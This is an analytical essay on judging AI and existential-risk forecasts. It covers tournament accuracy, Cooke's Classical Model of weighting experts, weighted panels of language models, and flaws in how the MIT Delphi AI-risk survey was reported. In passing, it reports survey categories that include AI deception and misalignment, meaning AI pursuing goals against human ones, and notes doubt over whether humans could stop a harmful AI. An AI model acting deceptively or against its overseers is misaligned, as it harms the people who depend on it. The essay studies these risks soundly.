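The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and domain experts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The two groups performed about equally well overall.

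The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Some kind of knowledge or forecasting skill clearly helped, but the type of expertise made little difference among participants.

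Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times as large as the largest difference between groups. Individuals also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and a formula that always predicts no catastrophe will have a good record until the first one occurs.

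Equal accuracy overall hides large differences between subjects. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did so by more:

| AI result | Probability given by domain experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
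| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, the domain experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

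In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may be because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will advance. If so, the AI experts may have done better because AI happened to advance quickly, and giving experts extra weight in every field would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the climate ones. This explanation is a guess, since there are only a few results in each field.

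### What short-run accuracy says about 2100

So far, participants' short-run accuracy has not shown whose long-run estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their short-run accuracy would therefore hardly change the combined estimates. A weak relationship is still possible, since a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill.

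The AI results are better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about its dangers. The experts gave each of the four results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because the same general advance in AI produced them all. If we treat them as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more on how fast AI will advance.

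That conclusion does not directly apply to the 12% estimate for a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for extinction rises only to 1% when they assume that AGI arrives by 2070, so they could admit they were wrong about the speed of progress and still disagree with the experts about the risk. No benchmark result shows whether an advanced AI system would try to harm people or whether humans could stop it.

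Even waiting to see what happens will be a weak test of these forecasts. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and experts put it at 12%. If none has happened by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1. For the 2030 forecasts, the ratio is 1.003 to 1. A catastrophe by 2100 would favour the experts by 5.6 to 1. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes new kinds of forecasting tournament, says long-term debates tend to stall because there are no reliable ways to weigh the competing claims.

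Old forecasts offer little help, because many were too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. The prediction could count as true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on the economic effects of AI and one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have done so, and the domain experts gave 9%. The institute will then be able to test whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, though eight years is only about a tenth of the time to 2100.

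## Weighting experts by tested performance

Organisers can test experts on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and weight the experts by their results instead of their self-ratings. The best-known method is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, foodborne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

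### From ten answers to a weight

Experts in the Classical Model answer each question with a range instead of a single estimate, usually by stating a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose an engineer gives 30%, 50% and 70% for the share of a country's old dams that leak. She thinks there is a 5% chance the true share is below 30%, an even chance it is below 50%, and a 5% chance it is above 70%. Her three percentiles create four intervals, and over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

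The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. If *s*ₖ is the share of the *M* true values that fell in interval *k*, and *p*ₖ is the expected share, the mismatch is

$$T = 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$$

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Organisers take it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The formula gives these scores for some possible results on ten questions:

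| Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because ten true values cannot split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. An expert whose ranges contain every true value scores only 0.55, since 90% ranges should miss occasionally. Too many misses lower the score much more. An expert with four misses scores about one-eighth as much as an expert with two, and an expert with six scores less than one-fiftieth as much as an expert with four.

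Experts could do fairly well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the organisers set a background range that covers everybody's answers and the true value, plus 10% at each end. For percentages they can simply use 0 to 100. If *r*ₖ is the share of the background range that interval *k* takes up, the information score for the question is

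$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

On a background of 0 to 100, the engineer who said 30%, 50% and 70% scores 0.55, and one who said 40%, 50% and 60% would score 1.15. An expert's overall information score *I*ᵢ is the average over the calibration questions.

The weight is proportional to the product of the calibration score *C*ᵢ and the information score, with a cut-off α below which experts get no weight:

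$$w_i = \frac{C_i\,I_i}{\sum_{j:\,C_j \ge \alpha} C_j\,I_j} \ \text{ if } C_i \ge \alpha, \qquad w_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose two engineers answer ten calibration questions. The first gives wide ranges, with an average information score of 0.55, and the four intervals of her ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. The second gives ranges about half as wide, with an average information score of 1.15, and his intervals contain 1, 6, 2 and 1. Multiplying calibration score by information score gives 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 for her and 0.39 × 1.15 = 0.45 for him, so each gets about half the weight, because his narrower ranges make up for his lower calibration. If six of the ten true values had fallen outside his ranges, three on each side, his product would have been 0.002 and his weight less than 0.5%. A cut-off of 0.05 would then have excluded him.

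Organisers usually test every possible cut-off. They combine the experts' answers at each one, score the combined answer as if it came from another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores. The highest cut-off leaves only the best-calibrated expert, so the method sometimes gives one person all the weight.

The weights then apply to the experts' whole distributions for the target question. Averaging the percentiles instead can give badly misleading results. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

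Small differences in calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges on ten questions, but four of the first expert's medians were exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median, so the first expert scored 0.39 and the second 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated and that the gap should not count against the first. The weighting formula would still give the second expert about twice the weight if their information scores were similar.

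### The validation record

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when the combined answers were judged on the same questions that had set the weights. The product of its calibration and information scores was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

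This is an easy test, because the organisers had chosen the weights to suit those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The advantage shrank but did not disappear. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, including the original 33:

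| Result on held-out questions | 33 studies | 49 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weighting won | 26 | 42 |
| Typical ratio of its score to that of equal weighting | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Its calibration score relative to that of equal weighting | about 75% | about 80% |

If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins in 33 studies would be about 1 in 1,000. But a good result on the questions that set the weights did not guarantee a good result on new ones. In the San Diego study, performance weighting scored 0.61 on the questions that set the weights, against 0.36 for equal weighting, but less than half as much as equal weighting on new questions.

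The last row of the table shows that performance weighting was less well calibrated on held-out questions. It won because its ranges were narrower, with an information score about twice as high in the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, because doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% range, while the average calibration score fell only from 0.54 to 0.43. That may suit someone budgeting for dam repairs, but someone assessing a rare disaster may prefer the wider ranges of equal weighting, because the worst outcomes are at the ends of the range.

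Performance weighting also improved single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' medians as a baseline. Its error was typically 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median. The errors therefore fell by 32% and 39%, although Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%. Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions. Switching from equal to performance weights removed only about 12% of the remaining error.

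For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either set of weights.

Performance weighting helps more when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In Colson and Cooke's studies, its advantage on held-out questions correlated at 0.50 with the best expert's calibration, but almost not at all with the number of calibration questions. In the larger set, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high when it was below. Experts who score above 0.5 are uncommon, and about three quarters of the 530 scored below 0.05.

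### The objection that the scoring is circular

The validation studies judge performance weights by the same score that sets them, the product of calibration and information. Held-out questions only partly remove this circularity, because the score is the same. The statistician Robert Clemen therefore suggested also measuring how close the combined median comes to the true value. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who did this for 62 studies. The performance-weighted median was closer than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. This answers the circularity objection fairly well, though the predictions come from splitting the same questions in many ways and are far from independent.

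Other tests have been less favourable to performance weighting. Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40.

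Cooke replies that this procedure is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two have done equally well. If we remove one tail, the first expert appears four times as good, and the weighted forecast for the missing toss becomes 68% heads. If we remove a head instead, the forecast favors tails, so in both cases it leans away from the actual result.

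But the example assumes equal numbers of heads and tails. Averaged over all sequences that independent tosses could produce, the procedure correctly estimates how well weights based on the remaining tosses would predict a new one. So the bad forecasts partly reflect a real weakness of weights that change so much with one answer.

The weights can depend heavily on which calibration questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 across these sets. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results validate the weighting method, not any particular set of weights.

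### Whether ten questions are enough

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that ten questions are too few to tell experts apart. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020).

The scores in the first table partly support them. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will miss about three answers in ten, which can still give a score of 0.31. An expert whose ranges contain the truth half the time will miss about five and score around 0.014. Ten questions can therefore reveal severe overconfidence but usually not moderate overconfidence. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions and add that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten.

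Defenders of the method reply that experts differ by much more than Bolger and Rowe's example assumes. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. This ratio exaggerates the difference in skill, because a few extra misses can drastically lower the score, but it is hard to attribute all of it to luck.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times for each study. Shuffling should lower the panel's average calibration score if some experts are consistently better, but make no systematic difference if they differ only by luck. For example, two experts with two and six misses have an average score of about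 0.42, but if shuffling gives them four misses each, the average falls to 0.10.

The real panel's average was above the middle of the shuffled results in 42 of the 49 studies. By chance, this would happen in about half. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone could explain the result in about one study in five.

These results show that some experts are consistently better at setting ranges on the calibration questions. This is a stronger reason to exclude severely overconfident experts than to give one expert 52% of the weight and another 48%. An organiser could exclude those who fail and weight the others equally, but neither validation study tested that rule.

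### Whether the questions resemble the target

Good performance on the calibration questions is useful only if it predicts good performance on the target question. If the experts can recall the answers, for instance, the questions test memory instead of judgement under uncertainty. Hanea and Nane therefore prefer questions about data that will appear soon after the elicitation. If the target question is about childhood vaccination in Europe in 2030, organisers could ask about recent vaccination rates a month before the official report comes out. Their next choice is questions about unpublished past data from the same field or predictions in a neighbouring field, and their last resort is questions about past data from a neighbouring field.

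When a danger is new, organisers may have little choice but to test experts on related topics. One group needed estimates of how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently reached. There were no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They also cite two studies in which people who did better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

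The answers to target questions are rarely known, so all the validation studies above use experts' performance on some calibration questions to predict their performance on others. These studies cannot show whether an expert who gives good ranges for leaks in existing dams will also give good ranges for a kind of failure that has never happened.

The model is also harder to apply to yes-or-no events. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but Hanea and Nane report that few people have used it and that it needs many more calibration questions. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking for a frequency among similar dams, but they cannot easily do so for an event that could happen only once.

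### Adding discussion: the IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) leaves the choice of weights open. Experts research the question, then privately give a range and best estimate before a discussion and again after it, much as in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran. A facilitator guides the discussion, which can also take place by email or online, and the organisers combine the final, anonymous estimates mathematically.

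In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, working in groups of about ten. Most had better average Brier scores after discussion than before. But no comparison group answered twice without discussion, so the improvement may have come partly from the second attempt.

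Participants who wrote more comments and shared more sources also had better Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion helps, although more capable or motivated people may simply have been more active.

Weighting by past results made less difference. From the third year, the organisers grouped the previous year's best forecasters together without telling them. This group was more accurate than the others each year, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, Hanea and colleagues also applied Cooke's weights within the top group. This improved its accuracy slightly but not significantly, and they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. The group's members had already been chosen for accuracy, so they may have differed too little for weighting to help much.

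### Tested performance compared with self-ratings

The tournament also provides indirect evidence about self-ratings, because participants showed how sure they were by the width of their ranges. Among those who had answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between giving narrower ranges and being more accurate.

One version of the Classical Model still lets experts influence their own weight. Its "item weights" use an expert's information score on each target question instead of their average over the calibration questions, so experts get more weight on questions where they give narrower ranges. This is a form of self-weighting, but only experts with a good calibration score gain much from it. Hanea and Nane found that, in past studies, item weights made the combined answer more informative than fixed weights did 57% of the time, but better calibrated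 only 21% of the time.

Williams and colleagues provide a small direct comparison of tested weights with self-ratings. Three specialists helped to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. They rated their knowledge of the disease, the existing test and the new test from 1 to 5, and then answered ten calibration questions. Six of these asked for percentages and four for numbers of patients per 100,000 people. The last column averages the three self-ratings and turns them into weights:

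| Expert | Self-ratings (disease, existing test, new test) | Tested weight, all ten questions | Tested weight, six percentage questions | Weight from self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4.5, 3, 3 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Weighting the experts by their answers to all ten questions gave no weight to the one who claimed the most knowledge of both tests. Using only the six percentage questions gave that expert the most weight, and the tested weights were quite close to the self-ratings. The trial needed probability estimates, which are more like the percentage questions than the other four. Three experts are too few to show whether self-ratings work in general, but this case shows how much tested weights can depend on the choice of questions.

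The expert's answers to the four other questions may have differed because the scale was unfamiliar, and they moved closer to the other experts' answers during a group discussion. Weighting would have excluded this expert, even though discussion could fix the problem. Williams and colleagues compared the combined answers with the true values. The consensus the three experts reached under the Sheffield Elicitation Framework did best on two of three scoring rules. Cooke's weights did best on the third, which measured only the error of the median. The consensus had an advantage because the experts had already seen the questions once before discussing them.

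### Panels of language models

Language models can answer hundreds of calibration questions, so organisers can test them far more thoroughly than human experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts Cooke's approach to combine the answers of several models. Zheng and Zhang used the multiple-choice test MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Each model gave a probability for every option. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to measure the results.

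Their formula differs from Cooke's. They do not multiply calibration by information or apply a cut-off. If model *i* gave probability *q*ᵢⱼ to the correct answer on calibration question *j*, its weight in that subject is

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln q_{ij}\right)$$

Each model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so a model with a mean of 80% gets twice the weight of one with 40%. A confident mistake sharply lowers a model's weight because it gives the correct answer a probability near zero.

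The table shows the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro for a panel of three strong models and for a panel that added four others of varying ability:

| Method | Three strong models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| One tested weight per model | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Separate tested weights for each subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |

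Tested weights helped most when the models differed in ability, as weighting theory predicts. But on the mixed panel they did no better than the best single model. The combined answer did make fewer confident mistakes. It was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model. Equal weights reduced these mistakes just as much.

Zheng and Zhang also added to the three strong models five artificial experts designed to be confidently wrong about economics. Equal weighting then got 67% of the economics questions right, compared with 85% for one tested weight per model and 89% for separate weights by subject. The artificial experts' self-reported confidence would have been a poor guide to their accuracy.

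Even for language models, a separate weight for each subject improves on one weight per model only with enough data. With five calibration questions per subject, the mixed panel answered 85.9% of questions correctly using subject weights and 86.5% using one weight per model. With fifty, subject weights did better, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not carry over if the calibration questions differ from the target questions, which is a much smaller problem for a multiple-choice test than for estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

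## Surveys of AI risk, where the answers cannot yet be checked

Organisers can weight experts by tested performance only if they have suitable test questions, and few exist for catastrophic harm from AI. Surveys of this harm therefore depend heavily on who takes part and on what participants report about their own knowledge. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used an expertise filter, while several other surveys asked all participants the same questions.

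### How the MIT study worked

Saeri and colleagues are based mainly at MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. Their panel consisted of people who work on AI risk and had either at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of these completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form, and the organisers could not track how many people ignored those invitations. Almost half of the panel worked at universities, and nine people worked at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

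Judging by the published counts, the average participant claimed to know about 8.4 of the 24 risks. Lack of transparency in AI systems was the risk that the most participants claimed to know about (163), and environmental harm the fewest (34). Participants rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about.

For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. The organisers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

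| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
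| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The organisers kept the second description short so that participants would not fix on a particular policy or budget, but participants may therefore have imagined quite different measures.

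The first round took place in September 2025, and participants could revise their answers in October and November. Between rounds, they saw comments along with a summary written by a language model.

### What the panel answered

Saeri and colleagues averaged the points that participants gave to each level. They also calculated a mean severity for each risk. If *q*ₖ is the share of points on level *k*, this is

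$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,q_k$$

The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | People who claimed knowledge | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
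| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking, whether by misuse, by accident or because of the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

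Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment.

The ranking by mean severity is weak evidence of which risk is worst, because the top five scores lie within 0.05 of each other. Estimates with the same mean can also have very different chances of catastrophe. Someone who puts 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points on the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, has a mean severity of 3.45. Someone who puts 0, 10, 35, 55 and 0 has the same mean but sees no chance of catastrophe. This happens because the formula counts the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. This is why false information made the top five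 but misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) did not, even though the panel gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%.

The averages may also be much higher than the typical answer. For dangerous capabilities, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% with 120 raters implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is more than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below 0%, some answers must have been very high, and the median is probably well below the average. For example, if three quarters of the raters said 6% and one quarter said 68%, the average would be 21.5% and the standard deviation about 27 points, but the median would be 6%. Saeri and colleagues confirm that participants differed sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe.

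The written comments partly explain why. On misalignment, some participants thought that current AI systems have no goals of their own, while others worried about systems that by 2030 could complete a week or two of engineering work without help. The confidence intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not capture this kind of uncertainty, and would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong in the same direction.

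The comparison between scenarios depends less on who took part, because the same people rated both. They thought mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from power centralisation by about two fifths. But people who see the two scenarios side by side will probably give the one with mitigations a lower figure, and Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall. The researchers did not ask participants which measures would work.

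Participants also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that further evidence could settle disagreements about vulnerability, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely moral.

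### How the figures were reported

The study's averages are easy to misread. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% is an average probability, so it does not show how many of the panel held that view. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or kill millions of people. But participants estimated how much harm such capabilities would do, not whether AI would gain them, and their definition of catastrophe included financial losses with no deaths.

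The estimates for separate risks cannot simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps to build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same events accounted for all the risks, however, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warned against combining the figures into one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall chance, though one extra question would have provided it.

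### What counted as a catastrophe

Whether 10% is surprising depends on what participants thought they were estimating. A disaster that kills a million people is very different from fraud losses that reach $100 billion over five years, but both would count as catastrophic. One participant wrote that losses from scams worldwide were already far above "the catastrophic $20B level", having apparently divided the $100 billion threshold by five to get a yearly figure. Anyone who read the threshold that way could reasonably give a high probability that an already common harm would reach it just by continuing, while someone who imagined a single event costing $100 billion would give a much lower one. The organisers' definition does not make clear which reading is right.

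It was also unclear how much of a harm to blame on AI. A participant who rated unequal performance across groups asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system's mistakes, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Another, rating the loss of a shared sense of reality, cited the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements during the Covid pandemic, most of which would have happened anyway.

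Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on a forum for effective altruists, where Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection to the results in a comment. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may merely have become associated with the risks, as people build it into almost everything, without increasing them. This is a good question for inequality or false information, where large harms have many causes, but less of a problem for misalignment, which could not happen without AI. The organisers could test the idea by asking half of a panel about AI-related harm and the other half about the same harm from any cause. If the two halves gave similar figures for false information, we would learn little from the AI figure about what AI adds.

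Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. They also doubt that the kinds of harm are equivalent, since a permanent global dictatorship might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. They left the welfare of AI systems out of the main figures because none of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems.

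Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, citing guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams. The comparison is reasonable if the panel's figures are roughly right. But an engineer can support an estimate for a dam with inspections and the history of similar dams, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

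Other forecasts do not settle the question. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates on forecasting platforms. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced far lower figures for 2030, but they are hard to compare because it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

### What the expertise filter does

For each risk, the organisers of the MIT study averaged the answers of everyone who claimed expertise in it, counting them equally however much they knew, and left out everyone else. Some reports describe this filter as weighting. In *MIT's AI risk study*, a marketing company's blog post, Chime wrongly claims that the organisers weighted responses by each participant's stated expertise. MIT's results website, *Delphi findings*, may have added to the confusion by using the label "expert-weighted mean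 severity" for an average whose weights are the points participants put on each level of harm. Chime also reports that misinformation and biased decisions outscored fears about AI capabilities, although participants gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe.

The difference matters because 152 of the 272 participants gave no severity rating for dangerous capabilities, so an analyst cannot recalculate the result with equal weights for everyone. The filter raised the estimate if concern about a risk leads people to claim knowledge of it, as in the earlier example of worried and unworried respondents, but lowered it if the best-informed people are less worried. An analyst cannot tell from the severity ratings which of these happened.

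But we can calculate how different the missing answers would have to be to change the main finding. Suppose that everyone who claimed a risk rated it, and that the average for the whole panel would have been exactly 10%. The people who did not claim the risk would then have had to give these averages:

| Risk | Average among people who claimed knowledge | Average among the others that would bring the whole panel to 10% |
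|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 0.9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 9.0% |

The filter alone is unlikely to explain why dangerous capabilities exceeded 10%. For that, the other participants, who also work on AI risk, would have had to put the average chance below 1%. A modest difference between the two groups would be enough to explain why false information exceeded 10%. Several of the 18 risks were probably just as close to 10%, so the count of 18 is much less certain than the finding that the panel was worried about dangerous capabilities.

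This calculation covers only the 272 participants, who had already chosen to join a survey about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned than other experts. Removing the filter would not correct for that, because people who never joined would still be missing.

The filter also leaves few respondents for some risks. Only 34 people claimed knowledge of environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. Many of those who claimed no knowledge of it were specialists in other AI risks, who might have judged its scale quite differently by comparing it with the risks they study.

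Organisers could test whether the expertise filter matters by asking each participant to rate three randomly chosen risks in which they had not claimed expertise. With 272 people, this would produce about 34 outside ratings per risk on average, as many as environmental harm received in total. The survey was already long, but organisers could make room by dropping some of the ratings for 14 industry sectors. If the outside ratings were similar to the specialists' ratings, the filter would make little difference. If they were much lower, organisers would still have to work out whether the specialists knew more or had been more worried to begin with.

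### The question that everyone answered

The filter did not apply to one question. All participants saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. The most popular choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence at scale (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

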